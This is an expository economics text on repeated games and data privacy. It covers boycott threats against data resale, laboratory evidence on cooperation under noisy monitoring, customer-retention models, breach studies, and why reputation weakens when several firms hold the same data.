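If both players treat a sign of resale as the start of a boycott with a fixed end, the data supplier's threat is subgame perfect for the same reason as a threat to leave for good. Good behaviour would not shorten the boycott, so the collector would resell anything she shared during it. Neither side can therefore gain by deviating alone.

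Both would gain, however, by agreeing to forget the warning. If the collector expects such a conversation to succeed, the threat no longer deters him. A payment from him to the provider is less vulnerable to this, because she profits from insisting on it. But the same profit gives her a reason to invent warnings, so the payment works only if both sides can see the sign. A boycott costs her money, and she has no reason to start one on a pretext. (An outside body that audits or fines the collector could avoid both problems.)

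### When only one side sees the sign

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, explain why private signs are harder to use than public ones. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with private signs, each player sees only his own noisy sign of what the other did. If one player is certain that his partner is cooperating, he will attribute a bad sign to noise. Punishing it would probably give the partner a bad sign too and set off retaliation, so he does better to ignore it. But if both ignore bad signs, each can cheat without being punished. Any equilibrium with some cooperation therefore requires players to randomise with finely balanced probabilities. In one such equilibrium, each player cooperates more often after a good sign than after a bad one, by just enough to leave the partner indifferent between cooperating and cheating. For the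 payoffs in their experiment, their formula gives a difference of about 37 percentage points.

The data game is a little simpler, because the collector can see a boycott once it has begun, but the provider may have no incentive to begin one. If she alone has seen the spam, the collector doesn't know that a boycott is due and keeps protecting her data. She could then keep earning 3 per period by saying nothing, and a collector who foresees this will resell. The collector could remedy this by compensating her for the boycott. If she withholds her data for one period and the collector pays her 3/0.9 ≈ 3.3 when she returns, she earns the same whether or not she boycotts, so she has no incentive to ignore a sign of resale or invent one.

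Another remedy is to make private information public. Aoyagi and colleagues cite research on cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins, whose members went to great lengths to let one another know their sales. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, apply the same idea to firms that agree to tell each other about security breaches. In one example, a firm gains G from every other firm that discloses and loses L by disclosing its own breaches. In a single round, no firm discloses, even when G is greater than L/(N − 1), so that all N firms would be better off if everyone did. Nobody can fully verify a firm's reports, but Naghizadeh and Liu show that sufficiently patient firms can sustain disclosure if a public system rates those reports, even imperfectly. Without such a system, a platform where firms can tell each other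 whom they suspect of holding back is enough.

### How people behave in noisy repeated games

Several laboratory experiments have tested whether people cooperate when they can see each other's actions only imperfectly. The participants played abstract repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, with no personal data involved, and both players could cheat. The experimenters told them how the noise worked, whereas a provider of personal data rarely knows her d or f.

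In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play a repeated game. In each round, a player could give up 2 points to give the partner a larger number, and the game continued to another round with probability 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8, and players knew when their own choice had been reversed but not when their partner's had. Participants cooperated 32% of the time when cooperation gave the partner only 3 points, in which case no cooperative equilibrium existed. When it gave 4, 5 or 8 points, a cooperative equilibrium existed, and the rates were 49%, 61% and 59%.

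With the benefit at 8 points, participants cooperated 78% of the time without errors and 82% with an error rate of 1/16, a difference that was not statistically significant. At an error rate of 1/8, cooperation fell to 59%. The possibility of error also made participants more tolerant. After a partner's first defection, they kept cooperating in 42% of cases without errors, 77% at the lower error rate and 66% at the higher one. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an error. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the study, from 2016.

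A partner can exploit this kind of tolerance. One popular strategy in the experiment was to punish only after two defections in a row, and Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that a player could beat it by alternating between defection and cooperation. The data game has a similar weakness. Suppose the provider boycotts permanently only after warnings in two consecutive periods, and the collector can also see the warnings. With d = 0.3, f = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, a resale just after a period without a warning earns the collector 2 and costs him about 0.5 in expected future income.

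Aoyagi and Fréchette varied the noise more widely, with 240 participants and a continuation probability of 0.9. After each round, both players in a pair saw the same number. It averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had, with random error around each average. The table compares participants' payoffs with the highest that a symmetric equilibrium allows, on a scale from 0 for no cooperation to 1 for full cooperation.

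| Noise in the public sign | Highest equilibrium payoff | Participants' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.85 |
| Low | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Medium | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| High | 0 | 0.47 |
| No sign at all | 0 | 0.27 |

Payoffs fell as noise increased, as the theory predicts, but participants did worse than the best equilibrium when noise was low and better when it was high. Future punishment does not explain all of the cooperation, since people who met a new partner in every round still scored 0.42. With experience, participants cooperated more in the treatments where the theory allows cooperation and less in the others. The deterrence conditions therefore seem to predict whether cooperation will rise or fall better than they predict its level.

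Private signs harmed cooperation less than the theory suggests. In the experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, 206 people played with a continuation probability of 0.9, and the noisy signs were wrong 10% of the time. Over the last four games, participants cooperated in 46% of rounds when they saw each other's actions perfectly, 58% when the signs were noisy but public, and 46% when they were noisy and private. Permanent punishment after the first bad public sign would have secured only 37% of the gains from full cooperation, but few people were so strict. The most common cooperative strategies in both noisy treatments tolerated a single bad sign, although participants with private signs were slower to resume cooperation after a punishment than those with public ones.

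People may use better evidence to punish more harshly, so it does not necessarily increase cooperation. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, gave 144 participants public signs that were wrong 20% of the time. The errors were independent in one treatment. In the other, the two players' signs always matched if both had done the same thing, so a mismatch proved that exactly one had cheated. The games continued with probability 0.8. Cooperation can be an equilibrium only if this probability is at least 0.81 with independent errors, but 0.54 is enough with matching signs, so the theory predicts more cooperation in the second treatment.

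Cooperation was almost identical, at 79% with independent errors and 78% with matching signs. Bao and colleagues estimate that with independent errors, 76% of participants cooperated whatever they saw. With matching signs, they estimate that 40% stopped cooperating for good at the first mismatch and another 16% punished a mismatch more briefly. Participants could chat for two minutes before each game, which may help explain why they were so trusting. If data providers behaved the same way, clearer proof of resales would make their threats more credible but also end more relationships.

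### When players dislike revealing themselves

In the models so far, a player minds being caught only because of how his partner will respond. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, in *Privacy, Patience, and Protection*, consider players who also dislike what an outside observer learns about them. Each player is either patient, caring about his long-run average payoff, or impatient, caring only about the current round. The players see each other's actions perfectly, and each wants to hide his type from the observer.

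In the main example, two buyers repeatedly bid for an item worth 6 to each of them. They can bid 0 or 2, and ties are broken at random. If both bid 0, each gets 3 on average, and if both bid 2, each gets 2. A buyer who bids 2 against 0 gets 4 and leaves the other with nothing. An impatient buyer would normally bid 2, since this always earns him more in the current round. But if the outsider is watching and only an impatient buyer would bid 2, the bid reveals that he is impatient. If hiding this is worth more to him than the 1 he would gain by bidding 2 against 0, he bids 0 like a patient buyer.

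Gradwohl and Smorodinsky prove that this holds for two-player repeated games in general. If outsiders can observe the players' actions, and an impatient player would lose more from exposure than he could gain by deviating in one round, the players can reach every payoff that the folk theorem allows patient players. If a law or a technology hides their actions from outsiders, an impatient buyer bids 2 at once, the other follows from the second round, and both end up with 2 instead of 3. In general, when both players are impatient, hiding their actions makes some efficient payoffs unattainable, unless the players could reach all of them by repeating equilibria of the single-round game. The same is true with only one impatient player if the game is symmetric and meets some technical conditions.

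The collector in the data game might face the same restraint. If a resale would reveal to investors or business partners that he cares only about the present, and this would reduce his payoff by more than 2, he would protect the data even if he placed no value on the provider's future business. A rule that kept his dealings confidential would remove this restraint.

The proofs rely on players who care only about the long run or only about the present, although Gradwohl and Smorodinsky find that the argument for the prisoner's dilemma also works with ordinary discount factors. The proofs also assume that players settle on the best equilibrium. Someone more worried about the worst equilibrium could reach the opposite conclusion, because hiding actions from outsiders can eliminate bad equilibria as well as good ones.

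## The fear of losing customers as a restraint on collectors

A provider who has threatened a boycott may be tempted not to go through with it, especially if she alone has seen the warning sign. Jullien and colleagues study customers who may leave a website after a bad experience simply because they expect more of the same and decide that the service is no longer worth it. The prospect of losing them can make the website careful with their data, without anyone having to carry out a threat or persuade others to join in.

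### What customers learn from experience

In the model, a website offers a free service for two periods. It earns some advertising revenue from every visitor and can earn more by selling a third party targeted access to that visitor. The third party may offer her something she wants (a good experience), harm her (a bad one) or have no effect (a neutral one). A sale can therefore benefit the visitor, unlike the resales in the running example.

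Jullien and colleagues illustrate the danger with an incident from 2009. An advertiser claiming to represent the internet telephone company Vonage bought space on the New York Times website, and for several weeks its advertisements looked legitimate. Then, at the start of a weekend, it replaced them with a false virus warning that urged readers to buy software that could steal their data. The newspaper had let an unfamiliar outside firm deliver the advertisements, and acknowledged that vetting that firm might have prevented the attack.

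Customers cannot see how often the website sells access to them. They also do not know how vulnerable they are to bad experiences, which may depend on how well their computers are protected. At the end of the first period, each customer revises her estimate of her vulnerability and decides whether to return.

Suppose that half of all customers are safe and the other half are vulnerable, meaning that they have a bad experience after one sale in five. Every customer has a good experience after a sale with probability 0.2, and nobody knows at first whether she is safe. A customer who has a bad experience learns that she is vulnerable. A good experience doesn't change her estimate of the chance that she is safe, because it is equally likely for everyone. A neutral experience is mildly reassuring, because it follows 80% of sales for safe customers and only 60% for vulnerable ones. If the website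 always sells, a neutral experience raises her estimate from 1/2 to 4/7.

Suppose also that 50% of customers return after a bad experience, 85% after a good one, and 90% after a neutral one with a website that always sells. (These rates rise in a straight line with the customer's estimate of the chance that she is safe.)

### Selling never, sometimes or always

A website that sells access to a customer gets the price at once but puts her future custom at risk. If it does not sell, her experience is neutral and she returns with probability 0.9. A sale lowers this probability on average by

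0.1 × (0.9 − 0.5) + 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.85) = 0.05.

If a returning customer is worth V to the website, selling pays when the price is above 5% of V. In general, let β and α be the chances of a bad and a good experience, and let R be the share of customers who return after each kind of experience. The website gains by selling if

price > V × [β(R_neutral − R_bad) + α(R_neutral − R_good)].

A fifth of the loss in the example comes from good experiences because they reassure customers less than neutral ones would have, although they do not deter anyone.

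How much it would have reassured her depends on what she believes about the website. If she thinks it never sells, she learns nothing from a neutral experience and returns with probability 0.85, just as after a good one. A sale then costs the website 0.1 × (0.85 − 0.5) = 0.035 of V. The website therefore never sells if the price is below 3.5% of V, and always sells if it is above 5%.

Between these two prices, neither always selling nor never selling is stable. If customers trusted the website completely, it would gain by selling. If they expected it to sell every time, neutral experiences would reassure them so much that the website would gain by not selling. In equilibrium, it sells some of the time, at a rate that leaves it indifferent between selling and not selling.

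| Price as a share of V | How often the website sells | Customers who return after a neutral experience |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% or less | Never | 85% |
| 4% | 42% of the time | 87% |
| 4.5% | 74% of the time | 88% |
| 5% or more | Always | 90% |

Jullien and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique and that the same three regimes appear in general. The value of a returning customer includes the advertising revenue she will bring, so a website protects its customers more if it earns a larger share of its income without their data. They therefore expect an online shop that earns its money from merchandise to be more careful than a social network that earns its money from personal information. A website is also more careful when the price of data is rising, because it loses more if a customer leaves before it can sell access to her later.

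This restraint also depends on customers' initial beliefs. If nearly everyone is safe, bad experiences are too rare to drive many customers away. If nearly everyone is vulnerable, customers already expect bad experiences, so having one changes few minds. When only one customer in ten is safe, for example, the price below which the website never sells falls from 3.5% of V to 1.3%.

The restraint is weak in the running example. Suppose the website earns 5 per period from each customer and 2 from a sale, with δ = 0.9. It will sell in the second period, so a returning customer is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 today. The sale price of 2 is 32% of that value, far above the 5% at which the website always sells. If the website expected to earn 5 in every later period, a returning customer would be worth 45 and the price would be 4.4% of that value, so it would still sell about 71% of the time. Much of the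 weakness comes from customers who return after a bad experience. If a bad experience drove every customer away for good and nothing else did, a sale would cost the website 0.1 × 45 = 4.5, more than the 2 it earns, and it would never sell.

In an extension of the model, the website can also pay to check whether a third party is harmless before selling it data. The website does the most checking at intermediate prices. A sale at a very low price is hardly worth the cost of a check. At very high prices, the website would rather sell to everyone than risk having to turn a buyer away.

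### Why a binding policy could mean less protection

In the running example, a collector who could commit to a policy would promise never to resell. Jullien and colleagues find instead that the website in their model would commit to selling data more often than it does when its policy is secret. The results differ because every customer in their model uses the website in the first period anyway, so a promise of protection attracts nobody new.

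To see what the website would gain, suppose the price is 4% of V. In secret, it sells 42% of the time. If it could bind itself publicly to sell every time, customers would find neutral experiences more reassuring, and 90% of them would return after one instead of 87%. More customers would also have bad experiences, but the overall share who return would be

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.85,

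the same as before. With these figures, 85% of customers return however often the website is known to sell, because the reassurance and the bad news balance out. Selling more would therefore cost it no customers on average, and its total income from data sales and returning customers would rise from 0.87V to 0.89V.

When customers cannot see whether the website sells their data, it has a different reason to hold back. If it does not sell, the customer has a neutral experience and takes this partly as a sign that she is safe, although no third party has tested whether she is. This can make an individual customer more confident than she should be, but it does not fool customers on average, because they know the website's incentives and allow for them. Economists call this signal jamming.

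However, a website would find it hard to convince customers that it will protect them less. If it announced that it would sell every time, it could still quietly turn buyers away, and customers would expect it to. Jullien and colleagues therefore find that a law making announced levels of protection binding has no effect on a single website, as long as it would still choose to sell to every interested buyer in the second period. A law requiring websites to disclose afterwards how often they had sold would leave protection unchanged or reduce it.

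Less protection can benefit customers. A customer whose data the website never sells learns nothing about her vulnerability that could help her decide whether to return. More frequent sales always help her make that decision. They also help her in the first period if the average sale benefits her, and otherwise hurt her in that period. If they hurt her in the first period, whether she gains overall depends on how much she values the future.

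### Taxes and the right to opt out

An earlier version of the paper, *Privacy Protection and Consumer Retention* (Jullien, Lefouili and Riordan, 2018), also considers a tax on data sales. The tax lowers the price the website receives for a sale today. It also lowers V, the value of a returning customer, since the website will sell access to her later. But V falls by a smaller proportion, because it includes advertising revenue, which is not taxed. The price therefore falls relative to V, and the website protects its customers at least as much as before. A tax at the same rate on all revenue would have no effect.

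With the payoffs in the running example, a 50% tax reduces the price from 32% of V to 1/(0.9 × 6), or about 19%. The website would still sell every time, and would sell less often only if the tax were more than about 88%.

A right to opt out can help or hurt the website. Suppose customers may forbid it to sell access to them, and do so only after a bad experience. Without this right, half of the customers who have had a bad experience return, and each who returns is worth 7 in the second period, so the website expects 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 per dissatisfied customer. With the right, more of them return, but each who does is worth only 5. The website gains from offering the opt-out if more than 70% return, since 0.7 × 5 is also 3.5.

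If the rate rises to 80%, the website offers the opt-out voluntarily. It then loses less from a bad experience, so it has less reason to prevent one and may sell more often in the first period. If the rate rises only to 60%, the website would not offer an opt-out unless the law required it to. If the law did, the website would lose more from a bad experience and would protect its customers at least as much as before.

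The extra protection also has drawbacks for customers. Those who opt out only after a bad experience must have thought at first that the average sale was good for them. They therefore lose some beneficial sales in the first period and learn less about their own vulnerability. The 2018 version concludes that a tax or an opt-out rule does improve consumer welfare when intrusions are sufficiently likely or damaging.

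### Breaches that reveal careless security

A firm can also harm its customers by failing to protect their data from thieves. Toh (2017), in *Incentivizing Firms to Protect Consumer Data*, models an online seller that holds customers' payment details and decides once, at the start, how much to invest in security. The more it invests, the more likely its website is to be secure against attack. A customer cannot see whether the website is secure, but she may discover fraud after a breach and conclude that it is vulnerable. She then decides whether to buy there again.

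Customers give a website a reason to invest in security only if they would leave on learning that it is vulnerable. A customer's expected loss from a purchase is the chance that the website is vulnerable, times the chance of fraud if it is, times the part of the damage she bears. Suppose fraud costs her 100 and happens with probability 0.2 in each period if the website is vulnerable. Buying from a website she knows is vulnerable then costs her 20 on average. If she values the purchase at 15, she may buy while she thinks the website is probably secure, but will leave once she learns that it is not. If she values it at 25, she will stay even then.

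Banks weaken a website's incentive to invest in security when they refund victims of fraud. If the bank covers 90% of the damage, the customer's expected cost falls from 20 to 2, so she stays even if she values the purchase at 15 and would otherwise have left. The bank bears the other 18, which the website ignores when it decides how much to invest. The incentive is also weak when breaches are hard to detect.

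Toh's customer leaves only if she expects to lose more than the purchase is worth to her, so the size of her loss matters. It does not enter the deterrence condition for a boycott, because a provider who boycotts has decided in advance to leave after a warning.

Toh also finds that policies meant to raise investment through reputation can make the customer worse off. If the bank in the example stopped refunding losses, the website would have more reason to invest, but the customer would pay the full cost of any fraud that still occurred.

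Jullien and colleagues say their equations can also describe investment in security, with a breach in place of a harmful sale. They contrast their results with a later version of Toh's work, in which firms invest too little. In their model of data sales, a website may protect its customers too much, depriving them of offers they would have welcomed.

### When the relationship is about to end

In the last period of the model, the website sells to every interested third party because it has no future business to protect. Customers know this in advance, but many return because the service is worth more to them than the expected harm. The website therefore does have future business to protect in the first period.

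In the running example, no customer would deal with a collector she expects to resell her data. If both sides can foresee the last period, the provider withholds her data then, so the collector has nothing to lose by reselling in the period before. She therefore withholds her data in that period too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so she never supplies any. A known end date therefore does more damage when customers would refuse to deal with a collector they expect to resell than when many would put up with him.

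A website that can recognise its customers may protect new ones and sell access to those who will not be back. In the 2018 version of the model, some returning customers can hide their identity, for example by deleting cookies. The website has to treat them like new customers, so protecting new customers also means giving up the chance to sell access to some who will not be back. If the share who hide is small and a condition on how customers respond to protection holds, the website protects new customers less as this share grows, which can harm them.

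A collector may also go out of business without planning to. Suppose he values next month's income at 95% of today's, and the provider notices one resale in ten and responds with a permanent boycott. With the payoffs in the running example, the boycott deters him only if δ is at least 0.80, so his chance of surviving the month must be at least 0.80/0.95, or about 84%. If it falls below that, he starts to resell, even though neither the price of the data nor the chance of detection has changed.

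The genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 and put its business up for sale, including its customers' genetic data. A non-profit organisation led by Anne Wojcicki, a co-founder of the company, bought it that summer for $305 million and promised to honour its privacy policy. The sale was open and supervised by a court, unlike the secret sales in the models, but customers still depended on the buyer's plans. A buyer has reason to fear losing customers if it wants to run the service, but not if it wants only the records.

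### Whether customers leave in practice

Most field evidence on customers' reactions comes from data breaches rather than deliberate resales. Customers may forgive a firm whose data are stolen more readily than one that sold their data for profit, because the first firm usually gains nothing and may have been careful. But the breaches in these studies are public knowledge, while a resale may never come to light. The studies therefore offer evidence about how people react once they know of a leak, but little about how often they would find out about a resale.

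Turjeman and Feinberg (2024), in *When the Data Are Out*, studied a severe breach at a matchmaking website for people seeking extramarital affairs. They had no unaffected group for comparison because all users learned of the breach at the same time, so they built comparison groups from people who had joined earlier and had used the website in a similar way up to the same stage of membership. According to Michigan News' *Data breaches* (2019), an article on the research, users searched and sent messages less after the breach and became noticeably more likely to delete photos. Some users evidently took back data rather than closing their accounts.

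Studies of breached firms find that customers spend less money or time with the firm, but the effect usually fades within a few months. Such a reaction may be too mild to deter a resale. If each customer in the running example cut her use by a tenth for three months, the collector would lose at most 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is less than the 2 he gains from the resale.

Other research suggests that many customers come back after a breach. In a study described in The Conversation, one-third returned without changing their passwords, and more than half returned after making some changes. The researchers suggest the reason may be privacy fatigue, the belief that trying to keep one's data secure online is futile.

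People whose own data were not affected by a breach may also react to it. *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time*, a study of Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal, cites earlier research that found strong reactions to breaches among the general public and potential victims. If so, a firm could lose more customers than in the model of Jullien and colleagues, where each customer learns only from what happens to her.

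Surveys of brands give conflicting results. In *Hacking Corporate Reputations*, Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2024) examined 287 breaches at public corporations between 1999 and 2015, comparing changes at breached firms with changes at other firms in the same industry and year. For a smaller set of years, they also had consumer surveys rating each brand's strength from 0 to 100. In the two years after a breach, brand strength was 2.59 points lower than it would otherwise have been, or about 5.6% of the average score.

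Makridis (2021), in *Do data breaches damage reputation?*, studied 45 companies between 2002 and 2018 and found that a firm's reputation improved by 26–29% after an average breach. Only the largest and most prominent breaches harmed reputation, by 5–9%. Both effects were concentrated in industries that deal directly with consumers.

The explanation is probably that the surveys measure different things. *Any Publicity is Good Publicity?* (Makridis, 2020), an account of an earlier version with 43 companies, describes the index as a survey of senior business executives that combines how many of them know a company with how favourably they rate it. News of a breach can make a little-known company more familiar, which raises its score even if none of its customers trusts it more. The ratings in Akey and colleagues' study come from consumers and measure their regard and loyalty, so they are better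 suited to the retention models.

The estimate for the largest breaches is also uncertain. In the earlier version, the 11 largest breaches reduced the two measures of reputation by 14–18%, about two to three times as much as in the final version. With so few breaches, changes in the sample or method can alter the estimate considerably.

Neither study measured whether customers left after a breach. Akey and colleagues had data on customer losses from credit-card and bank records, but used them only for other corporate scandals, such as product controversies and poor labour practices. Customer losses rose after these scandals, but only by about 5% of a standard deviation. Like a resale of data, many of these scandals result from the firm's own decisions.

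Investors also react to breaches. Akey and colleagues found that breached firms' shares lost about 1.5% relative to what market movements would predict, from ten trading days before the disclosure to thirty days after it. In the running example with δ = 0.9, a relationship with a provider is worth 50 to an honest collector, so a 1.5% loss would be 0.75. That would not deter a resale worth 2, even if every resale came to light. Lost customers may account for only part of the fall in share prices, because investors also allow for legal costs and fines.

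The longer-term damage may be greater. Akey and colleagues found that the ratio of a firm's market value to its book value was lower by at least 0.49 in the two years after a breach, and by at least 0.27 when they extended the period to four years. A 1.5% fall in the share price would reduce the ratio by 0.49 only if the firm had been worth about 33 times its book value, so most of the decline must have another cause. Some of it may come from customers leaving gradually. But the breached firms may also have differed from the others in ways that affected their later value. The same ratio was the only characteristic that reliably predicted, though weakly, which firms would suffer a breach.

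Firms behave as if a breach threatens their reputation. After a breach, they gave about $0.7 million to $1.5 million more to charity each year than comparable firms and discussed IT security more often in their annual reports, but they did not spend more on advertising. Only firms in consumer-facing industries increased their donations, and firms raised wages only if the breach had exposed employees' records. This suggests that firms direct their efforts at the people whose goodwill they need.

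Such efforts could weaken the restraint on collectors. If a firm can win back its customers with donations, a breach of trust costs it no more than the donations and the business it loses in the meantime. In the running example, a collector who could repair his reputation for less than 2 would gain by reselling the data and paying for the repair afterwards.

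## One collector or several: who is blamed for a leak

A collector has to repair its reputation only if people know that it resold their data. A woman who has given her phone number to a single firm can blame that firm when strangers start to call. If she has given it to ten firms, she can't tell from the calls alone which of them resold it. Yao's *Reputation for Privacy* studies whether fear of a bad reputation can still keep firms honest when people give their data to several of them.

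### Yao's results for one, two and many firms

In Yao's model, firms that hold consumers' data play a long-run game with consumers, who monitor them imperfectly and may not notice when a firm sells their data. A monopolist that is patient enough can overcome the hold-up problem through its reputation. If consumers detect a sale, they know the monopolist made it, and the punishment persists. Yao's dissertation, *The Role of Information in Marketing Strategy*, which contains another version of the study, describes the monopolist's reputation as permanently destroyed.

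When several firms hold their data, consumers may learn that one has sold it without knowing which, so the penalty for selling is only temporary. The seller also ignores the harm to the other firms. Yao finds conditions under which two firms lose the ability to commit even if they are arbitrarily patient. As the number of firms increases, reputation fails under any conditions, because each firm is penalised less for selling but not rewarded more for holding back. According to the dissertation, the failure persists when monitoring is endogenous (determined within the model) or asymmetric.

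CUHK Business School uses mobile phones to illustrate the contrast. Apple controls both the hardware and the software of the iPhone, so iPhone users can easily blame Apple for a leak, while Android users deal with many manufacturers and developers and often cannot tell which app was responsible. The comparison is loose, because iPhone users also install apps from outside developers and have the same trouble telling which one leaked their data.

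### Why patience may not help

The running example can separate Yao's two causes, although the numbers and boycott rules below are illustrations and do not come from the model. As before, a resale earns a firm 2, and an honest firm earns 5 per period from each customer. A customer notices a resale with probability 0.3.

If she deals with only one firm and leaves it for good, a resale costs the firm an expected 0.3 × 5δ/(1 − δ). This is 13.5 at δ = 0.9 and 148.5 at δ = 0.99, so a more patient firm expects to lose more. If she stays away for just one period, the expected cost is 0.3 × 5δ, which never exceeds 1.5 and is therefore less than the gain of 2, however patient the firm is. A two-period boycott would deter a firm with δ of at least 0.76, so a temporary penalty can work if it lasts long enough.

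A customer who doesn't know which firm leaked her data has a reason to keep a boycott short. Suppose she uses two firms, knows that exactly one of them has resold her data and expects it to continue, and thinks each is equally likely to be responsible. Sharing with either firm gives her a benefit of 3 and an expected loss of 0.5 × 4 = 2, so she still gains by dealing with both. If she used only one firm, she would be certain it was responsible, and sharing would leave her with 3 − 4 = −1. She could still threaten to boycott both firms for years, but if she carried out the threat, she would lose a benefit of 3 per period from the innocent firm.

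A separate problem is that the reseller ignores the harm to the other firm. Suppose she does boycott both firms for one period after a warning, and δ is close to 1. A resale then causes each firm, guilty or innocent, an expected loss of 1.5. If one company owned both services, it would lose 3 and gain 2, so it would not resell. Two separate companies each weigh only their own loss of 1.5 against the gain of 2, so each resells. With five firms, the total harm to the others rises to 6, while the reseller's own loss is still 1.5.

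### How one resale hides another

A firm's resale is also harder to notice when others are reselling. Suppose the customer depends on another service whose owner resells her data, and that she puts up with it because she needs it for work. She already sees a warning with probability 0.3, whatever the first firm does. If the first firm resells too, the probability rises to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, which is 1.7 times as high. If two other firms already resell, it rises from 0.51 to 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, or only 1.29 times as high. In general, with m other resellers, the likelihood ratio is

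(1 − 0.7^(m+1)) / (1 − 0.7^m).

With the payoffs in the running example, deterrence requires a ratio above 1.4. If there is one other reseller, the threat of a permanent boycott can deter the first firm from reselling if its δ is at least 0.82, compared with 0.57 if it were the only possible source. If there are two other resellers, no boycott based on such warnings can deter it. Resale can therefore spread. Once two firms have started, a third has no reason to refrain, and each new reseller makes the next one's contribution harder to detect.

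These figures are for a market where resale has already begun. Whether resale begins depends partly on where the false alarms come from. If they all come from outside, such as from spammers who guess addresses, adding honest firms does not change the likelihood ratio. But each firm may also add false alarms, perhaps because thieves steal its records or because its ordinary marketing looks like spam from a stranger.

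Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each firm causes a warning with probability 0.05 if it is honest and 0.3 if it resells, independently of the others. The customer cannot tell which firm caused a warning, so she permanently boycotts all of them after any warning.

| Number of firms | Chance of a warning if all are honest | Chance if one resells | Likelihood ratio | Lowest δ that deters resale |
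|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% | 6.0 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 10% | 34% | 3.4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 23% | 43% | 1.9 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 37% | 54% | 1.45 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 40% | 56% | 1.39 | None |

With ten firms, deterrence fails even though every firm starts out honest. With nine, it is already nearly worthless. Even if the customer chose the mildest boycott sufficient for deterrence, each honest firm would earn an average of only about 0.5 per period instead of 5, because it would spend most of its time being punished for false alarms.

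Two firms do rather well in this table, but Yao finds conditions under which two firms fail no matter how patient they are. The table assumes that customers are willing to abandon both firms permanently, whereas the penalty in Yao's model is temporary when consumers don't know which firm sold the data. The table's results are less credible if customers are unlikely to punish an innocent firm forever.

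### Signs that show who deviated

The same difficulty arises in the theory of group incentives, which deals with people whose separate actions produce one shared result. A group can punish all its members when the result is bad, as Green and Porter's cartel does after a low price, but this also hurts members who did nothing wrong.

Under the folk theorem of Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, players can avoid punishments that destroy value only if the signs help to show who deviated. The signs do so with one provider and one collector, but not with two collectors and a shared warning, because a resale by either collector raises the chance of that warning by the same amount. The provider then cannot demand compensation from the firm that resold her data or send more business to the honest one, so she can only use punishments that destroy value.

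Changing when players act can restore some of the missing information. In an example from *Designing Efficient Resource Sharing For Impatient Players Using Limited Monitoring* (2013), two players see only a shared signal, which is either good or bad. They play a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the two players' average payoff is higher when one cooperates and the other defects than when both cooperate. If they take turns cooperating, only the player whose turn it is can gain by cheating, so a bad signal points to that player. The arrangement requires more patience from the players when cheating has less effect on the chance of a good signal.

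A customer could copy this by dealing with two collectors in alternate months and blaming each for leaks that appear in his month, but she would earn 3 per month instead of 6. The scheme also fails if a collector keeps his copy of her data and resells it a month later, because she will blame his rival.

### When customers can switch

These examples leave out that competition makes a customer's threat to leave easier to believe. She loses a service worth 3 per period to her if she leaves a monopolist, but she loses nothing if she can switch to an equally good rival, which then gains a customer.

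This works well if each customer uses only one firm, because she then knows whom to blame. Suppose two firms have 100 customers each, and both resell every customer's data each month. Each month, 30% of each firm's customers notice and move to the other firm, unaware that it resells too, so both firms keep 100 customers. If one firm stops reselling for a month, it gives up 2 per customer, or 200 in total. None of its customers leave and 30 arrive, so it begins the next month with 130. Even if it then resumes reselling, the 30 extra customers bring in 7 each, or 210, which is worth 189 today at δ = 0.9. Twelve extra customers remain a month later and are worth another 68 today. The firm therefore gains 257 for the 200 it gave up, even if it always planned to resume reselling.

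Suppose instead that each customer uses both firms and drops one of them at random after a warning. If one firm resells, an honest rival loses her with probability 15%, because she blames it for half of the warnings the reseller causes. If the rival resells too, its risk rises to 25.5%. With five firms, four of which resell, the fifth loses her with probability 15.2% if it is honest and 16.6% if it resells. Honesty then barely reduces its risk, much as Yao finds when the number of firms grows.

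Switching is thus most likely to protect customers when they use one firm at a time or can observe what each firm does. The number of firms a person uses also matters in *Competition, Privacy, and Multi-Homing* (Zogheib, 2023), where two digital firms compete on price and on how much data they disclose, and each customer decides how much information to provide. It can be optimal for a firm to disclose no data when people sign up to only one firm, but the firms' strategies are more complex and may shift completely when people use both. Disclosure is part of what each firm offers, so this shift does not depend on customers blaming the wrong firm for a hidden sale.

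If customers could check privacy as easily as price, firms with good practices would have reason to advertise them. The best firm would do so first, the next best would follow to avoid being taken for the worst, and eventually customers would suspect any firm that stayed silent. Economists call this unravelling. Cooper (2023) notes in *Does Privacy Want to Unravel?* that there is little evidence of this, since firms readily advertise low prices but hesitate to discuss their data practices. Firms may be silent because customers already get the privacy they are willing to pay for. They may also be silent because this is a lemons market, where buyers cannot tell good quality from bad and therefore will not reward the good. Cooper holds that we need to know which explanation is right before calling the market a failure.

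Some firms seem to win customers by emphasising privacy. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Research Shows How Companies Can Gain Advantage by Prioritizing Customer Privacy* describes a study in which privacy commitments worked better for well-liked brands with strong reputations, and in risky situations, such as after a data breach or in industries where misuse is common. They may matter less in health care and finance, where customers generally assume strong protections already exist. Even an honest firm would find it harder to attract customers from a rival that resells their data if the honest firm had no established reputation.

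### When one firm's leak affects its rivals

Data breaches offer some evidence on how far suspicion spreads. In *Data Privacy*, Martin, Borah and Palmatier (2017) ran an event study of breaches affecting 414 public companies, measuring how share prices moved when the news arrived. A breach hurt both the company that suffered it and its rivals. A more severe breach, however, did more damage to the breached company and helped the rivals.

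Together, the two forces in this section could produce that pattern. A minor breach may make investors worry about the whole industry, while a severe one may persuade them that customers will move to a competitor. The study measured share prices, so it cannot show how many customers moved.

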